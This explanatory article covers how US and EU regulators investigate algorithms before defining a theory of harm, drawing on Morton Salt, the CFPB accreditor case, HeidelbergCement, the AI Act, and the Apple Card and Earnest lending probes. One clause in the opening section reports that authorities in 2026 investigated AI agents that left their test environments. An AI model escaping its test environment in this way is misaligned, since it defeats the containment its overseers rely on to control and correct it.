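# Investigating algorithms before the harm is defined: enforcement cases and what they imply for auditing frontier AI

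## How an agency can investigate before it knows what was wrong

An algorithmic investigation is an inquiry by a public authority into software that scores, ranks, identifies or advises people. In the United States, the investigators are mostly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which deals with loans and other consumer finance, and the state attorneys general. In the European Union, they are the national data protection authorities, which enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and more recently the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. These authorities have investigated lending models, a childcare benefits system, facial recognition in shops, social media, chatbots and, in 2026, AI agents that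 left their test environments.

Many of these inquiries begin with a sign of trouble, such as a complaint spreading online or a newspaper printing leaked documents. Officials start asking for records before they have a theory of harm, which is an account of whom the conduct hurt, how it hurt them, and which law, if any, it broke. The opening theory is what the agency said it was looking for at the start. The final theory, which is often different, is what it alleged, found or settled on at the end. Courts in the United States and Europe let agencies investigate before they can say which law was broken, within limits the courts worked out in disputes over salt, college accreditation and cement.

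### The parts of a theory of harm

A complete theory has four parts. The injury is the loss somebody suffered. The causal path is the steps by which the company's conduct produced that loss. The legal duty is the rule the company broke in doing so. The measure is the test that would show whether the injury happened and how large it was, including the comparison group and the size of gap that counts.

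Suppose a company sells car-rental firms a score from 0 to 100 that predicts whether a customer will damage the car. The firms ask anyone who scores below 40 for a $1,000 deposit. A local newspaper finds that nearly everyone from one district has to pay it.

So far the investigator has only an oddity. The injury might be the deposit, or the trips that people gave up because they could not afford one. The cause might be repair bills. If the company trained its model on the cost of past claims, and garages in that district charge more, careful drivers there will get the scores of careless ones. But drivers in the district may really damage more cars, in which case the score is accurate and there may be no wrong.

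The legal duty depends on facts the newspaper did not have. If the company told customers that the score reflected only their own driving record, the wrong may be a false statement. If most residents belong to one ethnic group, it may be disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If the company never checked its scores against actual damage, an agency might charge a process failure, meaning a failure to test, document, disclose or monitor. The agency can treat that failure as a wrong without proving any particular bad outcome.

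An investigator needs different evidence for each of these duties. To prove the false statement, she needs the company's marketing and a list of the model's inputs, but hardly any statistics. To prove disparate impact, she needs scores broken down by ethnic group, which the company may never have collected, and some view of how wide a gap is too wide. To prove the process failure, she needs the test reports or an admission that there are none. The practical case for letting agencies request records early is that they need the records to choose a legal theory. An agency that had to settle its theory first would have to guess which records to request.

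### Unfair and deceptive practices

US consumer law leaves much room for such choices because Congress wrote its main prohibition in general terms. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and the FTC (2025) sets out a separate test for each adjective in a memo on its own powers. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if a company says, does or leaves out something material, and a reasonable consumer in that situation would probably be misled.

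The deception test depends in large part on whether a claim is "material". The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception explains that a claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. If a claim is material, the Commission treats injury as likely too, reasoning that people would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the Commission asks what a reasonable member of that group would have understood.

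The two tests therefore require very different amounts of proof. To call the rental score unfair, the FTC would have to show a substantial loss (or a likely one), show that customers could not simply have rented from a firm that did not use the score, and weigh the loss against any benefits of the score, such as lower prices for other customers. To call it deceptive, the FTC would have to compare a sentence on a website with a list of the score's inputs and show that the sentence mattered to customers. An agency that starts out worried about an injury but finds it hard to measure has an obvious reason to charge deception instead. Most state consumer protection laws contain similar bans, so state enforcers have the same incentive.

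### What an agency can demand before it sues

The FTC may bring a case only when it has "reason to believe" that somebody is breaking or has broken the law, but it can open an investigation without meeting that threshold. Its main tool for investigating suspected unfair or deceptive practices is the civil investigative demand (CID), a compulsory request that an agency can send before filing a case. According to the FTC, a CID can require existing documents, oral testimony and physical objects, as well as written reports and answers to questions, which an ordinary subpoena cannot require. This is useful for investigating an algorithm because a document explaining how the model uses a certain input may not exist until an agency makes the company write it.

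A recipient who objects can petition the Commission to limit or cancel the demand, and the full Commission decides. If the recipient still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. The court can punish the recipient for contempt only if the recipient disobeys that order.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the Commission a broader power to order a company to file special reports or written answers about its organization, business, conduct, practices and management. The Commission can use the answers for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, such as the one it published in October 2016 on firms that make their money by asserting patents. Companies must still answer, and one that ignores the order and then a notice of default owes a penalty for each day after a thirty-day grace period. A 6(b) study is the nearest thing in US consumer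 law to an open-ended audit, meaning one that begins without a fixed list of harms or pass marks, but it gives the Commission the company's own account rather than a test of the product.

State attorneys general can issue similar demands, which some states call subpoenas and others call civil investigative demands (CIDs). Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* describes what usually happens next. The recipient negotiates with the attorney general's office, tries to narrow the requests, and objects to their burden or relevance. If that fails, the recipient asks a state court to quash the demand or waits for the state to seek enforcement. Recipients are unlikely to block a demand, because state laws on investigative subpoenas can be permissive, as Law360 (2026) notes, and the state judges who hear these motions may sympathize with the regulator.

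### Morton Salt and the right to be curious

The rule that an agency may demand information before alleging a violation comes mainly from a dispute over salt pricing. The FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, eighteen other producers and a trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a federal appeals court had issued its own decree backing the order. The companies filed reports to show that they were complying. Nothing more happened for a little over four years. Then, in September 1947, the Commission told them to file new and far more detailed reports, with prices, terms of sale and freight rates going back to January 1944. The trade association and some of the producers did so, but Morton and International refused. They argued that the Commission was on a "fishing expedition" because it had not charged anyone with a violation.

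In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, and ruled for the Commission anyway. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion rests on a difference between courts and agencies. Federal courts decide cases, so a judge can summon evidence only when it bears on a case already under way. Congress gives an agency the job of finding out whether anybody is breaking the law. Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." He added that the power in dispute was only a power to get information, and that the people who have the information usually have the most reason to withhold it. Even if the demand came from nothing more than "official curiosity," he wrote, the agency had a legitimate right to satisfy itself that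 a corporation was obeying the law.

The limits he set have governed such demands ever since. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency can meet all three conditions without naming a victim, an injury or a cause. The Court also faulted the two companies for never asking the Commission to narrow or clarify its order, and held that judges may expect a recipient to try that first.

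Jackson's opinion also settled how the FTC may use reports it demands under section 6(b), which was part of the authority the Commission had relied on. The companies argued that Congress had meant these reports for general economic surveys, not enforcement. The Court found no such restriction and held that the FTC may use the information for any of its duties, including a case over unfair practices. So even when a 6(b) study has no enforcement purpose, a company that answers it cannot assume its answers will stay out of a later enforcement case.

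The Commission in *Morton Salt* lacked evidence in 1947, but the decree already defined the forbidden practices, and the only question was whether the companies had resumed them. An agency that investigates a model because its results look odd may have neither the evidence nor the definition. Jackson's reasoning still seems broad enough to cover such an investigation, since it rests on the agency's duty to inform itself and not on the decree. However, the salt companies knew what the Commission wanted to find out, and how much the recipient of a demand for information is entitled to know became the issue in a later case.

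### The accreditor that refused to answer

Congress can require more of an agency than the Constitution does, and it did so with the CFPB. The Bureau had sued for-profit colleges over student lending, including the Corinthian and ITT chains. In August 2015 it sent a civil investigative demand to the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, a non-profit whose accreditation made students at such colleges eligible for federal aid. The Bureau asked the Council to list every institution it had accredited since January 2010, to name the people who had reviewed twenty-one of them, and to send someone to testify about how it had accredited seven.

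Each CID comes with a statement of purpose. In this one, the Bureau wrote that it wanted to determine whether anyone had engaged in "unlawful acts and practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges." It cited the two sections of the Consumer Financial Protection Act that ban unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in general, and "any other Federal consumer financial protection law." The Council refused to comply, and the Bureau asked a court to enforce the CID.

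The district court declined to enforce the civil investigative demand (CID) because it found that the Bureau had no power over college accreditation. The D.C. Circuit affirmed on narrower grounds in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges & Schools* (2017), holding that the Bureau had not complied with 12 U.S.C. § 5562(c)(2). That provision requires every CID to state the nature of the conduct that constitutes the alleged violation and the provision of law that applies to it.

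The judges observed that the Bureau had never explained what conduct it meant by "unlawful acts and practices", and had merely repeated the phrase when pressed in court. The Bureau therefore failed the *Morton Salt* test as well, because a judge who doesn't know what an investigation is about cannot decide whether a question is relevant to it, and probably cannot decide whether the agency has authority over it. The Bureau argued that it was interested in a possible connection between the colleges' lending and their accreditation. The court answered that this might be true, but the Bureau had not put it in the notice. The judges also thought the notice failed to identify the relevant law, because it cited two general prohibitions without describing any conduct they might apply to, and the catch-all phrase did not fix this. In their view, approving such wording would effectively remove the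 notice requirement from the statute.

This ruling is narrower than it may appear. The judges repeated that the Bureau may define an investigation generally and need not guess the precise character of the violations it might uncover. In a footnote, they declined to say whether a court should enforce a revised demand. One more sentence in the demand might have been enough, such as a statement that the Bureau was investigating whether accreditors had helped colleges mislead students about their loans. That would have identified the conduct and pointed to a legal duty. The Bureau could have worked out later what the injury was, how the conduct caused it and how to measure it. It would still have had to defend its authority, since it conceded that accreditation as such lay outside its powers.

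Congress used the same wording for the FTC's CIDs in section 20 of the FTC Act, so the lesson also applies to the agency that handles most federal algorithm cases. Section 6(b) has no equivalent sentence. An agency that cannot describe the conduct that worries it therefore takes less legal risk with a 6(b) study than with a CID.

### A new way into federal court

None of this binds state attorneys general, whose subpoenas depend on state law. State judges usually hear disputes over those subpoenas, but in April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier for some recipients to take their objections to federal court instead.

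First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious non-profit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. The state's attorney general, who had set up a "strike force" on reproductive rights and issued a consumer alert about organizations of this kind, served it with a demand for documents under the state's consumer protection law. According to Law360, he initially suspected that First Choice might be misleading donors and clients about its services. The demand covered 28 categories of documents, by Sidley's count, and sought the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular web page. First Choice sued him in federal court under Section 1983, the civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials for violating the Constitution, arguing that the demand would frighten donors away and so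 burden its freedom of association. The lower courts dismissed the suit because no state court had yet ordered First Choice to hand anything over, so in their view it had not suffered an injury that a federal court could hear.

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment and sent the case back to the appeals court. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's summary, *United States Supreme Court Decision*, the Court reasoned that the demand hung over the organization like a "sword of Damocles", and donors had sworn that they would be less willing to give if the state might learn their names. The attorney general replied that he had exempted one donation page and had offered to keep the names confidential. The Court considered those points relevant to how heavy the burden was, but the only question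 before it was whether there was a burden at all.

That question concerns standing, meaning the right to have a court hear the complaint. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) stresses that the justices did not decide whether the demand violated the First Amendment. Law360 notes that they discussed only rights of association, so it is unclear how a challenge based on another right would fare, and that they did not say whether the threat of a future enforcement suit is enough injury. Federal judges can still decline to hear a case while certain state proceedings are pending. A state court's final judgment can also defeat a federal suit that was filed first. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the VDARE Foundation's suit against New York's attorney general because, after VDARE sued, a state court had issued a final judgment enforcing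 the subpoena.

The decision helps technology companies less than its reception suggests. A company would have to show that the demand itself discourages protected speech or association, and most of what companies dislike about demands, including their cost, vagueness and exposure of trade secrets, has nothing to do with freedom of association. The Court also did not say that attorneys general need a theory of harm before they demand information. The decision may affect theories of harm indirectly, but lawyers disagree about how. King & Spalding expects that regulators may draft demands more carefully and explain why they need sensitive information, which would make their initial theories clearer. Law360 suggests that some will skip the long investigation and sue earlier, so they would have to commit to a theory with less evidence.

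### What European regulators have to state

European regulators, too, can demand information well before they accuse anyone. How fully they must explain the demand depends on the statute and, in competition law, also on how far the inquiry has progressed.

The GDPR is the most permissive of the relevant laws. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. It can also carry out audits and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. One of its tasks is to monitor how companies apply the Regulation, and Article 58 does not oblige it to name a suspected infringement when it requests information. The Regulation's preamble does call for binding measures to be clear, written and reasoned, and national procedural law can add further conditions. Article 5(2) makes companies responsible for demonstrating that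 they comply with the basic principles of data protection. An authority can therefore begin by asking a company to justify its use of personal data, without having identified a victim.

Competition law is stricter, and it produced the main European ruling on vague requests. The European Commission suspected a cartel among cement makers, so it inspected their premises in 2008 and 2009, sent several requests for information, and opened formal proceedings in December 2010. In March 2011 it adopted a binding decision ordering HeidelbergCement to answer a 94-page questionnaire covering transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Commission said it was investigating suspected restrictions on trade (including imports), market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in the markets for cement and related products. The EU's General Court found this description very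 general but just clear enough.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and annulled the decision. The governing regulation requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request, and the Court read this to mean that the Commission must identify the infringement it suspects. The Commission does not have to share all its information or give a precise legal analysis, as long as it clearly indicates its suspicions. Without that indication, the company cannot tell how far its duty to cooperate extends, and judges cannot tell whether the requested information is necessary. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about relevance a year later.

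The European judgment goes further on timing. The Commission argued that a request for information belongs to an early stage, when it does not yet know much. The Court accepted the general point, noting that it had allowed looser wording in decisions ordering inspections because inspections come at the start. But this request came more than two years after the first inspections, and by then the Commission knew enough to be more exact. On this reasoning, an agency must be more specific as it learns more. The US notice rule does not depend on the stage of the investigation. The CFPB's notice was inadequate when the Bureau sent it, and an adequate notice does not become inadequate because the investigation has gone on for a long time.

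Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask providers of general-purpose AI models for the documentation that the Act requires them to keep, or for any further information necessary to assess whether they comply. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

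The phrase about legal basis and purpose matches the competition regulation almost word for word, so *HeidelbergCement* is the natural precedent for a company that wants to resist a request, though it may not fit perfectly. The cement judgment ties the purpose of a request to a suspected infringement, because the competition regulation gives the Commission its powers in order to detect forbidden agreements. Under the AI Act, the makers of the most capable models have a standing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could plausibly say that its purpose is to check whether a provider assessed a certain risk. That purpose refers to a duty without alleging a breach or any harm. It is unclear whether the Court of Justice would accept it. If it did, the Commission could easily justify a first request in general terms soon after an incident, but it would have much more difficulty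 justifying a fourth request that way a year later.

### Reading an investigation from its two ends

To find out whether a theory changed, an outsider has to compare documents from the start of an investigation with those from its end. The early documents may include a press statement, an emergency order, or a demand that the recipient published or somebody leaked, and the later ones a complaint, a settlement, a regulator's decision or a court's judgment. Little of what happens in between is public. FTC investigations are generally non-public until the Commission files a complaint, although its policies allow it to identify one when it considers that the public interest warrants it or when the target has already disclosed it. The Commission can also share confidential material with other enforcement agencies, so one agency may take up another's theory without any public record.

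The documents that become public are not a representative sample. The CFPB's notice to the accreditor is public because the accreditor refused to comply and the Bureau had to go to court. If the accreditor had answered the questions and the Bureau had lost interest, the notice would probably still be unpublished. An agency that drops a case often publishes nothing, so even the existence of the investigation may stay unknown. Public cases therefore lean toward those in which the agency ended up with something to charge, and they are no guide to how often an opening theory came to nothing.

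A difference between the initial demand and the final complaint or settlement doesn't always mean that investigators changed their minds. A lawyer who has read the accreditor case will list several practices and statutes in a demand to keep her options open, so if most of them are missing from the complaint, the agency may never have taken them very seriously. In a settlement, an agency may give up a charge it could have proved in return for a quick result. The first suspicion may also have been wrong. Officials seldom explain themselves, so an outsider can usually only infer which of these happened from the wording and dates of the documents.

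## Two lending algorithms: Apple Card and Earnest student loans

Credit is one of the few fields in which US investigators start with most of a theory of harm. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and since 1976 also by race, national origin, age and several other characteristics. For decades, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, also let regulators challenge disparate impact. Officials who hear that a lending algorithm is biased therefore know who the victims might be, what they may have lost and which law to apply, but they still have to find out whether the algorithm discriminated.

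Two state investigations started near this point. New York's bank regulator examined the Apple Card and found no unlawful discrimination. The Massachusetts attorney general examined Earnest, a student loan company, and alleged discrimination and much else.

### Twenty times his wife's limit

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple's advertisements described it as "created by Apple, not a bank," but Goldman's New York-chartered bank decided who got a card and on what terms. On November 7, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what spouses acquire during a marriage as belonging to both. He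 blamed sex discrimination and suspected the bank's algorithm, which a customer service agent had been unable to explain. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received far better terms than his wife, although they shared their accounts and assets.

The bank reviewed both couples' files again and, within days, raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that new cardholders had to wait six months to appeal. These changes made the original limits look arbitrary, although the bank may have been responding to the bad publicity rather than to credit risk.

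The department then opened an investigation into whether the bank had unlawfully discriminated against women. It had a group of possible victims, an injury (lower limits and refusals) and two laws to apply, ECOA and section 296-a of New York's Executive Law, which bans discrimination in credit. But it lacked a causal path, because nobody outside the bank knew how the model set limits, and the experiences of two famous couples could not show how it treated everyone else.

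### How the department looked for discrimination

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from the two companies, met with their representatives, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained the bank's underwriting data. It looked separately for two kinds of discrimination.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. The department looked for it but found no policy that gave women lower limits and no other sign that the bank deliberately judged women and men by different standards.

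Disparate impact requires no intent, so the department had to examine results. At the time, the federal test first required a regulator or court to decide whether a neutral practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. If it did, the lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would have met that need reasonably well. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), quotes the official commentary that set out this test.

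The department's statistical unit took data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch and the first complaints, and ran a regression analysis. Regression is a way of estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a result when they all vary at once. The department did not publish its equation, but a simple one for credit limits would be:

limit = a + b × (1 if the applicant is a woman, 0 if not) + c × credit score + d × income + e × existing debt

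The computer picks the values of a, b, c, d and e that best fit the data. If b is −$500, women's limits were on average $500 lower than those of men with the same score, income and debt. If b is close to zero, women and men with the same score, income and debt had about the same limit on average, even if women's overall average was lower.

The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the analysis did not support a finding of a fair lending violation. It also found that the bank had a program to ensure that its lending policy and statistical model did not use prohibited characteristics or produce disparate impacts. The department asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. In every case the bank could identify the factors behind the decision, such as credit score,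 income, debt or missed payments, and none was unlawful.

Outsiders cannot easily check the statistical finding, because the department published no coefficients, no average limits for women and men, and no list of the factors it held constant. It also did not explain how it knew which applicants were women. The finding may well be right, since the department had the whole applicant file for its state and no obvious reason to favor the bank.

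### Why spouses can get different limits

Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms. The department called this a common misconception. A lender may judge each applicant on their own borrowing record, and spouses with a joint bank account can have very different records. In some of the couples who complained, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card.

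An example with an invented lender shows how much two people's credit limits can differ as a result. Paul and Nora are married and share a bank account. Each lists the full household income, as the Apple Card application allowed, so their stated incomes are the same. The mortgage is in Paul's name, and each owes $2,500 on credit cards. The lender awards points for three things and offers a credit limit of $250 per point.

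| | Paul | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage in own name, paid on time (30 points) | 30 | 0 |
| Credit cards in good standing (5 points each, at most 20) | 4 cards: 20 | 1 card: 5 |
| Less than 10% of available credit in use (30 points) | $2,500 of $50,000, or 5%: 30 | $2,500 of $5,000, or 50%: 0 |
| Total points | 80 | 5 |
| Credit limit | $20,000 | $1,250 |

Paul's $20,000 limit is sixteen times Nora's. This is not disparate treatment, because the lender never asked for anyone's sex and Nora would have had the same limit as Paul if the mortgage and the three extra cards had been in her name.

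Disparate impact is harder to assess. Suppose this lender's married customers usually have the mortgage in the husband's name. Women as a group will then get lower limits, but a regression that holds mortgages, cards and credit use constant will still put b at zero, because the lender treats identical files identically. To judge the rule, an investigator would have to start from the raw gap between women and men, check whether a mortgage predicts repayment, and then look for a rule that predicts it about as well and disadvantages women less.

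The department's published conclusion, that similar applicants had similar outcomes, would be true of this lender too. The department may have done the further work without describing it. It also considered it lawful for lenders to use income, assets and credit history to predict default, in which case it makes sense to hold those factors constant. But it acknowledged that they often reflect past discrimination by race and sex, so a lender can comply with the law and still perpetuate inequality. It wanted legislators to strengthen and modernize the rules on credit scoring and lending discrimination. In this investigation, the choice of factors to hold constant mattered at least as much as the size of the data set.

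### What the department criticized anyway

Although the bank could explain its decisions to the regulator, it had not explained them to its customers. Federal law requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses credit, but not when it grants a lower limit than the customer expected. Customers with surprisingly low limits therefore received no explanation and, under the six-month rule, could not appeal promptly. The department noted that the bank dropped the rule very quickly once the press took an interest, which showed that it could have reviewed limits sooner.

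It attributed part of the trouble to haste, as the bank had faced internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date. The bank seemed unprepared for a model that approved people within minutes, sometimes with results that surprised them. The card also did not allow authorized users, who can spend on someone else's account without a credit check of their own, so couples who would normally have shared one account had to apply separately and could then compare limits.

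Most of the people who complained had good access to credit elsewhere, and complained because other lenders had led them to expect more. The department pointed out that their complaints were therefore a poor guide to who has trouble borrowing in general, but they were useful for identifying a customer service problem. By the time the department published its findings in March 2021, Apple's website explained what data the bank used, and the companies had started a program to help rejected applicants qualify.

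### The federal orders of 2024

On October 23, 2024, the CFPB issued orders against both Apple and Goldman Sachs over the Apple Card. Its *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman deals mainly with disputed transactions, such as charges for purchases the cardholder never made or goods that never arrived. Federal rules require a card issuer to acknowledge a written notice of a billing error within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute, and to resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first.

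The Bureau found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgments and about 145,000 resolution letters on time or at all. In tens of thousands of cases, it held customers liable for charges they said they had not authorized, without first making a reasonable investigation. It also sent credit bureaus hundreds of negative reports about amounts still in dispute. Apple designed the screens where customers reported problems but failed to pass some disputes on to Goldman, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc* page.

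The other charges concerned interest-free monthly payments for Apple devices, which the companies introduced in December 2019. Their advertising led customers to expect that anyone who bought an iPhone with the card would get the plan automatically. But customers had to choose it at checkout, where Apple's website offered "Pay monthly" without explaining there what it meant. Thousands of customers paid interest and complained that they had expected automatic enrollment. Until at least August 2020, a customer who had missed the option had to return the device and buy it again to get the plan. The Bureau also found that Goldman misled customers about which balance it would apply refunds to.

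The orders required Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and set aside at least $19.8 million to compensate customers, and required Apple to pay a $25 million penalty. Goldman consented without admitting or denying the findings, except those that gave the Bureau jurisdiction. Apple said it strongly disagreed with the Bureau's account, as ABC News reported in *Apple and Goldman Sachs must pay $89 million for mishandling Apple Card*. In September 2025, after Apple had paid, the Bureau terminated the order against it and waived any alleged non-compliance.

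In November 2019, the entrepreneur had alleged that a model gave women too little credit. The Bureau instead charged the companies over what happened to customers of either sex after they had the card, and it traced most of the damage to faulty software, poor procedures and staff mistakes. These charges were also far simpler to prove, because an investigator can count letters that a bank never sent without deciding which factors to hold constant. For the unfairness charge, the Bureau found that late and wrong decisions had cost customers money, that customers could not have avoided this because they had already reported the problem, and that the delays had no benefit that outweighed the harm.

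The public record shows no link between the two investigations. The CFPB's findings against Goldman do not mention credit limits, sex discrimination or New York's inquiry. Bloomberg Government, in *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024), called the Bureau's investigation "long-running", but that does not establish when it began or what prompted it. Both agencies noted the rush to launch. New York described the pressure in general terms, while the Bureau cited a contract term that let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay Goldman caused. The Bureau also found that Goldman's board received a report four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". This overlap does not show that the discrimination inquiry turned into a billing case, and it seems more accurate to treat them as separate investigations of one product.

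### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million but denied breaking any law. Little shows what the investigators first suspected, because no early demand or announcement is available. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed with a court, describes the Massachusetts Attorney General's investigation as one into "underwriting and targeted advertising," but it contains no allegation about how Earnest targeted its advertising. Earnest also promised never to ask loan applicants for access to their social media accounts, though no allegation mentions that practice. The investigators may have pursued something in these areas and found too little to charge, or dropped it in the negotiations.

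The allegations they did make concern how Earnest decided on loans. Applicants first had to meet fixed requirements, which the company called knockout rules. A model then scored each remaining applicant, and the score affected approval and the interest rate. Until 2018, employees could in practice override the model without the approval that written policy required from a senior credit officer or committee.

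One knockout rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before considering whether they could repay. Earnest used it until June 2023. The attorney general alleged that the rule created a "risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin, which is a weaker claim than alleging that it had produced one.

The claim about the refinancing model was stronger. The model's designers had picked the inputs and their weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often borrowers from a given college default. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, and that it affected both approvals and loan terms.

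### How a college can stand in for race

A proxy is an input that partly reveals a characteristic the lender may not use. A college's default rate can be a proxy for race, even though it doesn't record any applicant's race, if colleges with high default rates also enroll more students from a particular racial group.

Suppose two invented colleges, Northfield and Southgate, each have 1,000 former students who apply to refinance. At Northfield, 5% of borrowers default and 100 of the applicants are Black. At Southgate, 15% default and 600 of the applicants are Black. The lender deducts ten points from everyone who went to Southgate.

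Ten points are lost by 600 of the 700 Black applicants (86%) and 400 of the other 1,300 (31%). An investigator who looked for unequal treatment of identical files would find nothing wrong, because a Black graduate of Northfield loses nothing and a White graduate of Southgate loses the same ten points as her Black classmates. A regression that held the college's default rate constant would show nothing wrong either. The investigator has to treat the default rate itself as suspect and compare results with and without it.

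If Southgate graduates do default more often, the lender could have a legitimate business need to consider the school's default rate. But a person who wants to refinance a student loan already has a loan, and often a repayment history. If the lender could predict her behavior about as well from that history, it would have a less harmful alternative. The attorney general did not publish the size of the gap at Earnest or any evidence of how well the default rate predicted repayment. Because Earnest settled, no court examined either question. The most specific allegation of disparate impact also concerned an input that Earnest had stopped using in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

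### The tests that Earnest never ran

The attorney general's other main allegation, which did not depend on a measured gap, was that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, never tested the effect of certain inputs to the score, and never checked its employees' individual decisions for fair lending problems. One of its policies required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the officer never received any.

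The missing tests mattered more because Earnest designed its model for new student loans, in whole or in part, to reproduce decisions from its refinancing business. In that business, employees had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them. An employee could, for example, give better terms to somebody with a job at a top law firm, and applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different answers. If those decisions were inconsistent or biased, the new model would have repeated those flaws, and without tests nobody at the company would have known.

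The missing safeguards were a process failure, and the attorney general alleged that, separately or together, they were unfair or deceptive under Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts consumer protection law. On that theory, the office would not have had to prove that the newer models treated anyone worse because of race. The office also argued that the failure was deceptive because Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology, and customers could reasonably expect a lender to have checked that such technology was lawful.

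The last group of allegations concerned the reasons Earnest gave rejected applicants. When employees turned down an application by hand, they chose a reason from a drop-down menu that at various times left out some of the factors the models used, including college default rate and type of degree. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Later the company used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its result.

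### What the settlement requires

Earnest may no longer use a college's default rate or rank as an input, and it may not automatically reject applicants who lack a green card. Most of the other terms require it to produce the evidence that the investigators could not find. It must test its models and knockout rules every year and after certain events, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of every model, with its training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must store the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and the price for each application, and the repayment history for each loan. It must also use methods that keep its lending models interpretable, so that it can give accurate reasons for a refusal.

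An internal team oversees this work. The company must review its own compliance within 180 days, fix any problems it finds, report to the attorney general, and then send annual reports for three more years. The attorney general's office can ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts customers.

The settlement does not define a failed test. It sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up to reduce a gap, a question that also arose in the outside monitorship of Upstart, another online lender. Earnest could run every test on schedule, find a gap and conclude that it is justified, though the attorney general would at least have the figures needed to dispute that conclusion.

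### Similar law, opposite results

Both offices relied on ECOA and their own state's law, and both looked for disparate impact in automated lending. The lenders' records explain part of the difference in results. Goldman had a fair lending program to show the department, and it could reconstruct its decision on each person who complained. Earnest had no disparate impact tests, and some of its stated reasons for refusing loans were wrong. When a company has tested its system, a regulator can check the tests and perhaps close the case. Without tests, the regulator has to do the analysis and can also charge the company for not testing.

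But good records alone did not clear Goldman, because the department ran its own analysis on the full set of applicants. The lenders' practices also differed. Earnest had used an input describing other people who attended the same college, whereas the factors Goldman gave for its decisions on the complainants were mostly facts about the applicant's own finances. New York published a regulator's finding after an investigation, while Massachusetts published allegations that the company denied and no judge reviewed.

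New York was also answering a public accusation, so it reported on whether discrimination had occurred. Massachusetts faced no public accusation and could charge whatever it found. It could have objected to the missing tests even if every model had turned out to be fair. New York might have had something to charge too if Goldman's program had been as thin as Earnest's. The department mentions that, when examining other lenders, it had found and corrected inadequate training and safeguards.

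### Disparate impact in lending at the end of 2026

Federal support for this kind of case has since largely ended. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed disparate impact from their bank examinations that July and August, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to state that ECOA does not authorize the "effects test", the older name for disparate impact. The agency received about 64,500 comments and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026, effective July 21.

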